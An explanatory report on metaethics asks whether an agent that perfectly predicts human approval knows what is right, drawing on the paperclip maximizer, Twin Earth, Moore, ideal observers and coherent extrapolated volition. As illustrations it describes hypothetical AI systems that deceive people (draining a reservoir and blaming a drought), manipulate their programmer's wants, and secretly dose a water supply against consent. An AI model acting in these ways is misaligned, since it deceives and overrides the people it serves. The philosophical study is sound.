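# Predicting human preferences and knowing what is moral

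## The question and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is, including whether there are moral facts, what moral words mean, and how anyone could know that an act is right or wrong. These questions are more abstract than disputes over which acts are right. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, two people may disagree about physician-assisted suicide and still share a general moral theory. People with rival theories may also agree about the status of morality.

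One problem in metaethics is how morality relates to what people want and approve of. People's preferences and moral opinions are facts about their minds, and an observer could in principle learn to predict them. Philosophers disagree about whether an observer who could predict them all would thereby know what is right.

The problem is clearest with an observer who shares none of our concerns. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final goal (something it wants for its own sake) is to maximize the number of paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described one in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the wiki editors Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon credit the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list.

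Suppose such an agent predicts without error which acts people will call wrong. It wants to use a town's reservoir to cool a paperclip factory. It predicts that nearly everyone will condemn it for draining the reservoir, and it predicts how soon they will notice, so it drains the water slowly and blames a drought. Does it know that what it is doing is wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* takes moral knowledge to require, roughly, a moral belief that is both true and justified. The maximizer has many true and justified beliefs, but they are about people. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) compares "Augustine believed that stealing pears is wrong" with "Stealing pears is morally wrong". A historian can establish the first sentence without having an opinion on whether stealing pears is wrong.

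Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, compare two imagined machines. One works like a microscope and detects moral properties people had missed. The other works like a weather model, taking in circumstances and predicting the judgments people are likely to make. A prediction is correct if people go on to make those judgments. For the microscope, Frank and Klincewicz see no test except how well its answers fit our other values, principles and cases. The maximizer is a perfect weather model, so whether it knows that the draining is wrong depends on whether predicting moral judgments perfectly would also mean detecting moral properties.

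The rest of the difficulty is what "wrong" means. A resident says "Draining the reservoir is wrong", and the maximizer produces the same sentence. The word might refer to whatever human values forbid, whatever the speaker's own values forbid, or something that counts against the act for any agent, including the maximizer. If the maximizer uses "wrong" for whatever lowers the number of paperclips, it can know a lot about what is "wrong" in its sense and nothing about what the resident meant. So deciding whether it knows that the act is wrong requires some view of what would make the sentence true.

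### Four things a predictor may forecast

In this report, a predictor is an agent that accurately forecasts what people will want, choose, approve of or call right. This definition covers several different abilities, which we can distinguish using the example of an ordinary lunch.

Tomas eats on Fridays at a restaurant that serves a burger, salmon, lentil stew and mussels. He nearly always orders the burger. If a friend asks which dish he likes best, he sincerely says the salmon. He also thinks it is wrong to eat animals, so he judges only the stew acceptable. Suppose that if he knew all the relevant facts about farming, fishing and the nervous systems of shellfish, and thought them over carefully, he would conclude that mussels feel nothing and that harvesting lentils kills small animals that do feel. He would therefore approve of ordering the mussels.

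- The burger is his **choice**.
- The salmon is his **stated preference**. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, and people reveal their rankings both by choosing and by reporting, with results that can conflict.
- The stew follows from his **moral verdict**, his judgment that an act is right or wrong, whether or not that judgment is correct.
- The mussels have his **idealized approval**, meaning what he would approve of if he were fully informed and had reflected well.

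A predictor could get all four forecasts right without contradiction, but they differ in how they can be tested. A waiter can confirm the burger, and a friend can ask about the salmon and the stew. The forecast of idealized approval can't be checked this way, because Tomas will never be fully informed. It also depends on what counts as reflecting well. Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, for this kind of forecast. It would predict how we would have evaluated some outcome if we had thought about it very long and carefully, with better memories and more intelligence.

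Which dish Tomas *ought* to order is a separate question. Hardly anyone would try to answer it from the forecast that he will order the burger. The forecast that he would approve of the mussels under idealized conditions is more promising, because on some views rightness consists in idealized approval. Anyone who argues from prediction to moral knowledge therefore has to say which forecast they are starting from.

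Anyone who bases moral claims on predicted responses has to specify whose responses count. People can agree that capital punishment deters nobody and still disagree about whether it is justified, because some of them think certain crimes deserve it. A perfect predictor of verdicts could predict how each person would judge an execution, but concluding from those verdicts whether the execution is wrong requires a further premise.

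### The orthogonality thesis

The reservoir case assumes that a mind could be superb at predicting people and still want only paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general assumption the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with each point a possible agent. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which includes the maximizer's skill at predicting moral verdicts. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

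The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom adds that it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise claims only that at least one possible agent design has the goal in question. Nothing follows about every architecture or about what researchers will want to build. Someone who expects nearly all advanced AI systems to turn out kind can therefore still accept the thesis.

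Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips, and the strong form adds that such an agent needs no special complication or blind spot. He illustrates this with an alien who offers us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips without the payment should be able to reason about them at least as well. The reservoir case needs only one possible agent of this kind that is also very good at predicting people.

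Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think reason itself limits what a fully rational agent can want. Bostrom's formulation avoids part of that dispute. He grants that there might be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but replies that an agent could plan flawlessly without the faculty needed to understand them. The thesis is therefore compatible with moral realism, and it leaves open whether the maximizer has moral knowledge. Yudkowsky discusses a maximizer that predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about value, and he considers it an evasion to deny that it "truly understands" value. Whether he is right depends on what moral understanding requires, which a thesis about intelligence and goals cannot settle.

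### Reference, and water on Twin Earth

The reference of a word is what it picks out in the world, not how speakers think of it. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that two speakers can think of a word in the same way but refer to different things with it. Philosophers had long assumed that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines what the word applies to. He concluded that these assumptions cannot both be true.

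Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours and whose inhabitants speak English. The liquid in their lakes and taps looks, tastes and behaves like water at ordinary temperatures and pressures, and they call it "water", but it has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ, instead of H2O. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same in both places. After some chemistry, they would report home that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

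Putnam then moves the case back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. He imagines a typical speaker from each, Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, who have exactly the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. In his view, Oscar1's word "water" already referred to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, though their scientists would take about fifty years to find this out. The difference must therefore come from something outside the two men's heads.

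Putnam's explanation starts from how people introduce such words. A speaker points at a glass and says "this is water". The liquid in the glass serves as a sample, and the word then applies to whatever is *the same liquid*. Two liquids are the same if they share important physical properties, which may take a great deal of science to discover. An English speaker of 1750 who met XYZ might well have called it "water". He would have been mistaken, and later chemists who refused to call it water corrected his mistake without changing the meaning of the word.

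Reference can depend on other speakers too. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are identical. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because some people in his community can tell the two apart.

The example leads to the idea of a rigid designator, a term that Saul Kripke coined. In the definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, such an expression designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never designates anything else. (A possible world is a complete way things might have been.) "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as people saw it in the evening, is rigid. "The brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon" also picks out Venus as things stand, but it is not rigid, since cosmic dust might have dimmed Venus and left Mars the brightest. For "water", Putnam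 sets out two possible rules, which in slightly simplified form are:

Under the *relative rule*, a thing in any world is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the sample in that world.

Under the *rigid rule*, a thing in any world is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

Under the relative rule, water would have been XYZ if XYZ had filled the lakes. Putnam accepts the rigid rule, under which people in a world with lakes of XYZ drink something other than water. Once we have discovered that water is H2O, there is no possible world in which it is anything else, though we can imagine evidence that would convince us we had got the chemistry wrong. It makes no difference what people in the other world call their liquid, because we are using our own word to describe their world.

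Much of this rests on the intuition that XYZ is not water, which a University of Washington teaching handout calls crucial to the whole argument. Putnam later softened the claim about meaning. In his 1982 *Comment on Fodor's "Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem"*, he wrote that whether he would treat the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours depends on why he is translating it.

If one of the two rules also governs "wrong", it matters a great deal which one. Suppose everyone came to approve of torturing animals for fun. If "wrong" picks out whatever people disapprove of in the situation under discussion, the torture would not be wrong there. But if "wrong" rigidly picks out what our actual values condemn, the torture would still be wrong, and the people there would have come to use the word for something else.

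But speakers can use the same rigid word and mean different things. "Water" is rigid on both planets but refers to a different liquid on each. Putnam compares it to "I", whose reference depends on who says it, and argues that "water" has a similar but unnoticed component, since it means stuff like the water *around here*. A human's "wrong" and a maximizer's "wrong" could likewise both be rigid and refer to different things. Philosophers test whether moral words behave like "water" with a variant of the example called Moral Twin Earth.

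### The main positions

Stance-independent realists hold that wrong acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks, wants or would approve of. Wrongness can still depend on minds in other ways. The draining may be wrong because it leaves people thirsty and afraid, but not because anyone judges it wrong. On this view, the maximizer's forecasts of human verdicts are at best indirect evidence of what is wrong. If those verdicts track the moral facts, and the maximizer has good reason to think so, it can infer that the draining is wrong, much as one infers the temperature from a thermometer. But where people are mistaken, even a perfect forecast repeats their mistake. Everyone who succeeds in using "wrong" for the moral property refers to the same thing, though it is an open question whether the maximizer would succeed.

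Other philosophers accept that there are moral facts but hold that human responses constitute them. The moral microscope seems to make sense on this view, although Frank and Klincewicz, using a division they admit is simplified, think it makes no sense for anyone who denies mind-independent moral facts. If wrongness consists in what people would disapprove of on full information and good reflection, then an agent that forecasts this idealized disapproval is detecting moral facts. Forecasting ordinary choices, such as lunch orders, would not be enough. The maximizer could even borrow our word "wrong" and refer to what we refer to, as Putnam does with "elm". But it might still lack moral knowledge, because it might know that people would disapprove of an act and never form the thought that the act is wrong. Similarly, someone may know that Phosphorus, the morning star, is a planet without knowing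 that Hesperus, the evening star, is one, though both are Venus.

Speaker relativists think that moral words refer to standards set by the speaker. The resident's sentence is then true if draining the reservoir violates the resident's standards. If the maximizer has anything that counts as a moral standard, its own sentence is about that standard, and is presumably false because the draining produces paperclips. The maximizer can still know that the act is wrong by the resident's standards. G. E. Moore's classic objection to relativism was that it implies that two people who seem to contradict each other are merely talking about different things.

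Expressivists deny that the basic function of "wrong" is to refer to anything. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of the view, held that to call stealing wrong is to voice disapproval of it, as if one had said "stealing" in a tone of horror. The maximizer can report our disapproval with complete accuracy, but it has none of its own to voice. On Ayer's version nobody has moral knowledge, strictly speaking, because there is no moral truth to know. Later expressivists use a thinner notion of truth that lets them call moral judgments true, and they can say more exactly what the maximizer lacks, which is the attitude that a moral judgment expresses.

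Error theorists agree with realists that moral sentences attempt to state facts, but they hold that every sentence that calls an act right or wrong is untrue, because nothing has those properties. On their view, neither the maximizer nor the residents know that draining the reservoir is wrong. The maximizer's forecasts of people's preferences can still be true, just as it is true that seventeenth-century chemists believed in phlogiston, which does not exist.

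## The argument from accurate prediction to moral knowledge

Someone who thinks the paperclip maximizer does know that draining the reservoir is wrong could argue as follows:

1. The predictor knows what humans value and approve of.
2. What humans value and approve of fixes what is right.
3. Anyone who knows the facts that fix what is right knows what is right.
4. So the predictor knows what is right.

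The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. "Fixes" means that acts are right *because* people value or approve of them, which is a stronger claim than that approval and rightness go together.

### Whether the predictor knows what people value

The predictor's accuracy seems to show that it knows what people value. Suppose a film company asks to rent the town's church for a horror film, nobody has asked for anything similar before, and the predictor accurately forecasts how each resident will judge the request. It can't find the answer in a record of old verdicts, so it must have worked out something about the residents, such as how much the church matters to them and how badly they need the rent.

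A good record on past cases would not be enough. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

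Labelled examples always leave room for this kind of error. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". Any practical set of labelled pictures is consistent with an enormous number of these sortings. Yudkowsky's moral example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a public dispute. A program could not learn whether switching off her life support was murder from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labelled the pictures.

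The argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that the predictor is also accurate about new cases. In a case like Schiavo's, people may have no settled verdict until they have debated it, so the predictor has to forecast how the debate will end. If it can, we can grant that it knows what people approve of.

### Whether approval makes acts right

If approval makes acts right, it is easy to explain how people come to know right from wrong and why they care about it. This view also offers an explanation of stubborn disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes two people from different cultures, one of whom defends a rule that women must veil their faces in public. A relativist can hold that both have moral knowledge, since each knows what is acceptable in their own culture. A predictor that had mastered both cultures would seem to know what each of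 them knows. Like Moore, the entry rejects the relativist account because it implies that the two people are not disagreeing.

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* raises an older difficulty. Euthyphro proposes that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether the things are holy because the gods love them. Euthyphro answers that the gods love them because they are holy. Socrates points out that the gods' love then can't be what makes these things holy, since they must already be holy to be loved for that reason. The philosopher Katja Maria Vogt gives the usual modern version of Socrates' question, which is whether value is independent of attitudes or conferred by them.

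We can ask the same question about human approval. Do we approve of returning a lost wallet because it is right, or is it right because we approve? If we approve because it is right, its rightness does not come from our approval, and the second premise is false. A defender of the premise can reply that we approve for an ordinary reason, such as the owner's need for the money, and that our approval makes returning the wallet right. This answer is consistent and avoids Socrates's circle, but it seems to imply that keeping lost wallets would be right if we came to approve of it, even though their owners would need the money just as much.

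The defender might avoid that result by tying "right" rigidly to what we actually approve of, as Putnam ties "water" to the liquid in our actual lakes. Then a change in approval would not make it right to keep wallets. But this doesn't help if our actual approval is mistaken, and whole societies have approved of terrible things.

Prevailing opinion can also reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view in the United States and Europe was until recently that homosexuality is morally impure, and is now that gay sex is not inherently impure or unacceptable. If prevailing approval determines what is right, gay sex became acceptable when opinion changed, and anyone who defended it earlier was mistaken. But someone who has changed their mind about it is more likely to think they used to be wrong.

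### The slaveholding town

Suppose a slaveholding town answers 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions. It gets 40 wrong, including whether one person may own another, and the other 960 right.

Two predictors forecast the town's verdicts on 1,000 moral questions, 40 of which the town gets wrong. The first predicts every verdict correctly, so it repeats all 40 mistakes and gives 960 morally correct answers. The second mispredicts ten verdicts, all on questions the town gets wrong. Each question has only two possible answers, so those ten mispredictions are morally correct, and the second predictor gives 970 morally correct answers even though it predicts the town less accurately.

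The result depends on where the misses fall:

| Predictor | Correct forecasts of the town | Morally correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misses nothing | 1,000 | 960 |
| Misses 10 of the town's mistakes | 990 | 970 |
| Misses 10 questions the town gets right | 990 | 950 |
| Misses exactly the town's 40 mistakes | 960 | 1,000 |

Wrong predictions raise the moral score only if more than half of them are on questions the town gets wrong. If ten wrong predictions were spread at random among the 1,000 questions, the average moral score would be about 951. So when a town is usually right, predicting its answers more accurately will usually raise the moral score, but perfect prediction gives a score of exactly 960.

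The predictor with 970 correct answers doesn't know more about morality than the perfect one. It wrongly predicted that the town would condemn ten of its own practices, and those ten answers were correct about morality only by luck.

The example assumes that the town can be mistaken. A relativist who thinks that what is right is whatever the town approves of would deny this and give the perfect predictor 1,000 out of 1,000. On that view, an abolitionist in the town is mistaken whenever she disagrees with it about slavery. A defender of the premise who can't accept this might count more people's approval, including the enslaved people's if the town left them out, or use idealized approval instead of actual approval.

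### Knowing a fact under one description

If approval fixes what is right, then someone who knows what people approve of may also know what is right. One reason to think so is that moral properties may be identical to natural properties, roughly the kind that science can investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) sets out an argument for this by the philosopher Frank Jackson. The argument starts from supervenience, the claim that two possible worlds can't differ in their moral facts without differing in their natural facts.

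If we list the natural features of each possible wrong act and join the lists with "or", we get one very long property, "has the features on list 1, or those on list 2, or …", which every wrong act has. By supervenience, any act with all the same natural features as a wrong act is also wrong, so no other act could have the long property. Jackson adds that if two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property. So wrongness is the long property, and an agent that knows an act has the long property seems to know that the act is wrong.

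Critics dispute the claim that properties are identical if they necessarily apply to the same things. Any figure with three angles must have three sides, but having three angles and having three sides may still be different properties. Others doubt that a long list of descriptions joined by "or" describes a genuine property.

Even if Jackson is right, a person can know a fact under one description and not under another, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus. The maximizer might know that an act has the long property, or that everyone would disapprove of it, without knowing that the act is wrong.

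### Moore's open question

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that "good" does not mean the same as any such description. Suppose someone defines a good thing as one that we desire to desire. Moore asks whether it is good to desire to desire that thing. If the definition were correct, he would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore thinks the question is obviously much simpler than that, so "good" must mean something else.

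The usual modern version of the argument compares open and closed questions. "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is closed, because anyone who understands it knows the answer. "People approve of it, but is it good?" is open, because someone can understand it perfectly and still doubt the answer. The test works equally well with "right". Moore wrote that we would be "glad to know" other people's moral opinions, but that what we want to learn from teachers of ethics is "simply what is good".

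The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes several objections to Moore's open-question argument. One is that Moore assumes what he has to prove, since a philosopher who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. Another is that a correct analysis of a concept can be surprising, so a question may seem open only because we haven't fully worked out what we mean. Moore's defenders reply that when we accept a correct analysis, we eventually see it as obvious, and that this doesn't happen with "good". Even people who are convinced that only pleasure is good can see how someone might dispute it.

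The standard reply since the 1970s is that Moore failed to distinguish concepts from properties. The concepts of water and H2O are different, so nobody could find out that water is H2O by thinking about what "water" means. It took experiments to show that being water and being H2O are the same property. Goodness could likewise be the same property as being pleasant, or as having people's approval, even though it remains an open question whether something pleasant or approved of is good.

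Some philosophers think the comparison fails. Derek Parfit argued that our idea of water has a gap for science to fill, because water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which turned out to be H2O. He thought our idea of goodness has no such gap, because being good isn't a matter of having whichever property plays some role. According to the encyclopedia, there is no consensus on whether Moore's argument succeeds.

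The comparison with water defends the claim that approval fixes what is right, but it weakens the inference from knowing what people approve of to knowing what is right. A chemist who had never come across the idea of water could know that a tank held H2O without knowing that it held water, because she would still have to learn that water is H2O. Similarly, the predictor would still have to learn that approval fixes what is right, which accurate forecasts of approval don't establish. It would have nothing further to learn if "right" simply *meant* "what people approve of", but Moore attacked this claim about meaning.

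We could repair the argument by assuming that the predictor also knows that approval determines what is right. It could then infer that draining the reservoir is wrong, but only by relying on a metaethical claim that it did not get from its skill at prediction.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even someone who has moral knowledge can face an open question about what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but by a rival standard, which he calls "ought-twin", we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knew both facts could still wonder which to act on. One response is that knowing what we ought to do just *is* settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if settling is another factual matter, it has a rival twin too, and if it is a commitment, something other than knowledge has closed the question. If he is right, the maximizer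 could know that draining the reservoir is wrong and still have to decide whether to drain it.

### The two calculators

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first works out the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" and the second works out the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses '2', '+' and '3'?" The first is right only if it displays 5, but the second is right whatever it displays, because if it displays 7, its output is 7.

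Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the calculator that does arithmetic. In his view, when we wonder what we should do, we are asking something like what will save our friends from getting hurt, how we can all have more fun, and a thousand other things. If we were asking what we will decide to do, any decision would be correct. He builds a positive account of morality on this idea of a fixed question.

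A predictor of human verdicts is like someone who watches the arithmetic calculator and guesses what it will display. Unlike the calculator that reports its own output, this observer can guess wrong. But if a faulty circuit makes the display show 6, a perfect observer guesses 6, which is a correct forecast but wrong arithmetic. Likewise, the perfect predictor in the slaveholding town correctly forecasts 40 verdicts that are morally false.

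The calculators show that "What is right?" and "What will people say is right?" can be different questions even when they nearly always have the same answer. The comparison does not prove that morality resembles arithmetic, since a relativist could say that there is no moral counterpart of 5 and that morality consists only of our verdicts.

### An agent that does what the programmer wants

Yudkowsky also imagines a programmer who tries to build an agent on the principle "Do what I want". The agent's utility function, which scores possible outcomes, gives these values:

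| What the programmer desires | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | +20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | +60 |

At the start, the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to get. If the agent supplies X, as the programmer intended, it scores 20. It scores 0 if it makes 30 of Y while the programmer still wants X, or if it makes the programmer want Y but supplies only X. If it makes the programmer strongly want Y and also makes 30 of Y, it scores 60. The agent therefore scores 40 more by changing what the programmer wants than by supplying X. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable.

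Even if the agent ignored how strongly the programmer wants things, it could still have a reason to change what they want. Suppose the programmer wants X, and the agent scores 20 for satisfying any desire, with a 90 percent chance of supplying X and a 99.9 percent chance of supplying Y. Its expected score is 18 if it leaves the programmer alone, and 19.98 if it can reliably make them want Y instead. A ban on changing the programmer would also rule out talking to them, since conversation changes people. If only particular methods were banned, the agent would have a reason to look for others.

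This agent could predict the programmer's wants perfectly at every stage and still go wrong, because it scores each outcome by what the programmer wants *in that outcome*. Yudkowsky points out that people don't judge their own futures this way. If they did, they would be happy for someone to make them want something easy to get. He takes this to show that "merely wanting something doesn't make it right".

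In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky raises a similar objection against Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then take that happiness as their goal. Hibbard thought that a superintelligent machine would recognize smiles better than people do. Yudkowsky replies that even a machine that agreed with Hibbard about every smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

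One way to remove the incentive is to score every outcome by what the programmer wants *now*. The agent would then gain nothing by changing what the programmer wants. Yudkowsky says that flawed designs of this kind generally can't be patched, but this could be seen as a different design rather than a patch. The drawback is that if a slaveholder built such an agent, it would keep serving his old wants after he came to see that slavery was wrong.

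A predictor that can influence people could improve its record much as the "Do what I want" agent raises its score. If it persuaded everyone in the slaveholding town to answer "yes" to every question, it would predict every later verdict correctly without having learned anything about slavery.

### Forecasts as evidence

Forecasts of human verdicts are still evidence about morality to the extent that those verdicts are right. In the slaveholding town, verdicts are right 96 percent of the time. Someone who knew this, and nothing else about a particular question, could be 96 percent confident that the verdict the predictor forecasts is right.

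But reliability can vary with the subject. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions are about slavery and that all 40 of the town's mistakes are among them. The town is then mistaken on four out of five questions about slavery, so a forecast that it will approve of some way of treating enslaved people is evidence that the treatment is wrong.

The forecasts alone can't establish these percentages, because they can be perfect whether or not the verdicts they predict track moral truth. Frank and Klincewicz make a related point about machines that simulate human moral judgment, including its flaws. They hold that building such machines is compatible with every metaethical position, because the machines copy human psychology whether or not it detects moral properties.

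Widespread agreement might be a reason to trust the verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people everywhere share a few core values, including benevolence, fairness and loyalty. According to the encyclopedia, people in all cultures agree that one should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning toddler, even if it ruins a new suit. But cultures interpret these values differently, and people may not agree if the toddler belongs to a despised tribe.

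The agreement's value as evidence depends on what explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over how to explain moral beliefs. Gilbert Harman held that people's psychological attitudes explain them, and other philosophers have offered cultural or evolutionary explanations. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we think Hitler was evil because he *was* evil, since his character explains both what he did and why we condemn him. If Sturgeon is right, a forecast that people will condemn someone can be evidence that the person is evil, but if the condemnation is unrelated to moral facts, the forecast is evidence only about the people condemning.

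## Predicting what people would approve of after reflection

Suppose the people of the slaveholding town approve of slavery because they have never considered what it is like to be owned. A defender of the argument from prediction can reply that what is right depends on what people would approve of after reflection, rather than on what they approve of now. The predictor then has to forecast those reflective judgments instead of the verdicts people actually give.

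This repair is appealing partly because information often improves what we want. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon help. If he knew this, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. Loeb (1995) says that in similar changes of mind, the later desire seems to be progress over the earlier one, and the fuller information seems to be responsible.

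### Whose approval, and under what conditions

Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless means-end reasoning. He calls the improved person A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's position. We don't ask what A+ wants for himself, because his situation differs too much from A's. For example, A+ doesn't want more information, since he already has all of it, but A may badly need some.

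On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. A predictor could therefore learn what is good for Lonnie from those facts, without simulating Lonnie-Plus.

But what is good for someone may not be right. Suppose a farmer secretly takes more than his share of the reservoir's water. Farmer-Plus might advise him to keep doing it, if his crop depends on it and nobody will catch him. Railton moves from a person's good to moral rightness by asking what it would be rational to approve of, with full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. The neighbours' crops then matter as much as the farmer's.

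Roderick Firth's 1952 theory starts from an ideal observer rather than an improved version of the farmer. For Firth, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to a summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university, the observer knows every non-moral fact, perceives everything, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know which acts are wrong.

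David Lewis gave a more general definition in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), according to which something of the appropriate category is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He listed questions this raises, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. In the same symposium, Smith (1989) proposed a dispositional theory of rightness, which he saw as partly derived from a theory of value and so not in competition with Lewis's.

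To find out whether the farmer is acting wrongly, one would have to predict different things under these theories. Firth's theory requires predicting how a disinterested observer would react, and Railton's requires weighing everyone's interests. Under Lewis's definition, one would first need to know whether "we" means the farmer's family, the whole valley or humanity.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

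Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent machine should pursue people's idealized wishes. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also recommended theories based on ideal preferences. People's present desires conflict, both within a person and between people. This gives a machine told to satisfy those desires one more reason to change them, as the "Do what I want" agent would.

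Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, where the diamond really is. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if certain things about them were different. In Yudkowsky's formula, we would have to have:

- known more, as Fred would if he learned where the diamond was;
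- thought faster, and so perhaps found a simpler way to get what we wanted;
- been more the people we wished we were;
- grown up farther together, since people shape each other's views and a person extrapolated in isolation would be unrealistic.

The third condition is less familiar. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred would be horrified by the plan if he hated less, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

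The machine would then look for agreement among everyone's extrapolated wishes, counting how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent. He also wants the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the machine should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and visibly fail instead of guessing.

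This proposal about what a machine should do has a counterpart in metaethics. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, presents the theory that when we ask what is right, we are asking what we would conclude with more knowledge, more arguments and a better understanding of ourselves. If a trustworthy AI told someone that, if they thought about it longer, they would not want to eat cows, they would have learned something about whether eating cows is right.

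If the theory is true, a predictor of idealized responses has excellent evidence about morality. But like the predictor of ordinary approval, it would still need to realize that it is predicting what is right. Arbital answers Moore's open question with the familiar reply that a correct account of goodness need not be obvious. That reply defends the theory, but it doesn't give the predictor the belief that its forecasts are about what is right.

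### Telling a machine to do what is right

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a more direct approach, telling a machine to do what is morally right and leaving it to find out what "morally right" means. Its designers would not have to choose between Firth's observer and Yudkowsky's extrapolation, because if either was the correct account of rightness, the machine could discover that.

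Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses another of Bostrom's ideas to explain how a machine could pursue a goal without knowing what the goal requires. Suppose the machine's goal is to realize whatever values Bostrom has described on a sheet of paper in an envelope. The goal stays the same as the machine's beliefs about the paper change. The machine assigns each possible set of values a probability of being the one in the envelope, then scores an outcome by averaging its scores under those sets, weighted by their probabilities.

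The same method could apply to "do what is right". Suppose a machine assigns a 40 percent probability to the view that the right act is the one that most reduces suffering, and 60 percent to the view that rightness depends mainly on people's consent. It can secretly add a vaccine to a town's water or ask the residents first, which takes longer and leaves some people unprotected.

| Option | Score if suffering matters | Score if consent matters | Weighted score |
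|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate secretly | 10 | −5 | 1 |
| Ask first | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |

The machine asks first. If it later became 95 percent confident that reducing suffering is what matters, the secret vaccination would score 9.25 and asking 5.95. It would then vaccinate secretly, though its goal would not have changed.

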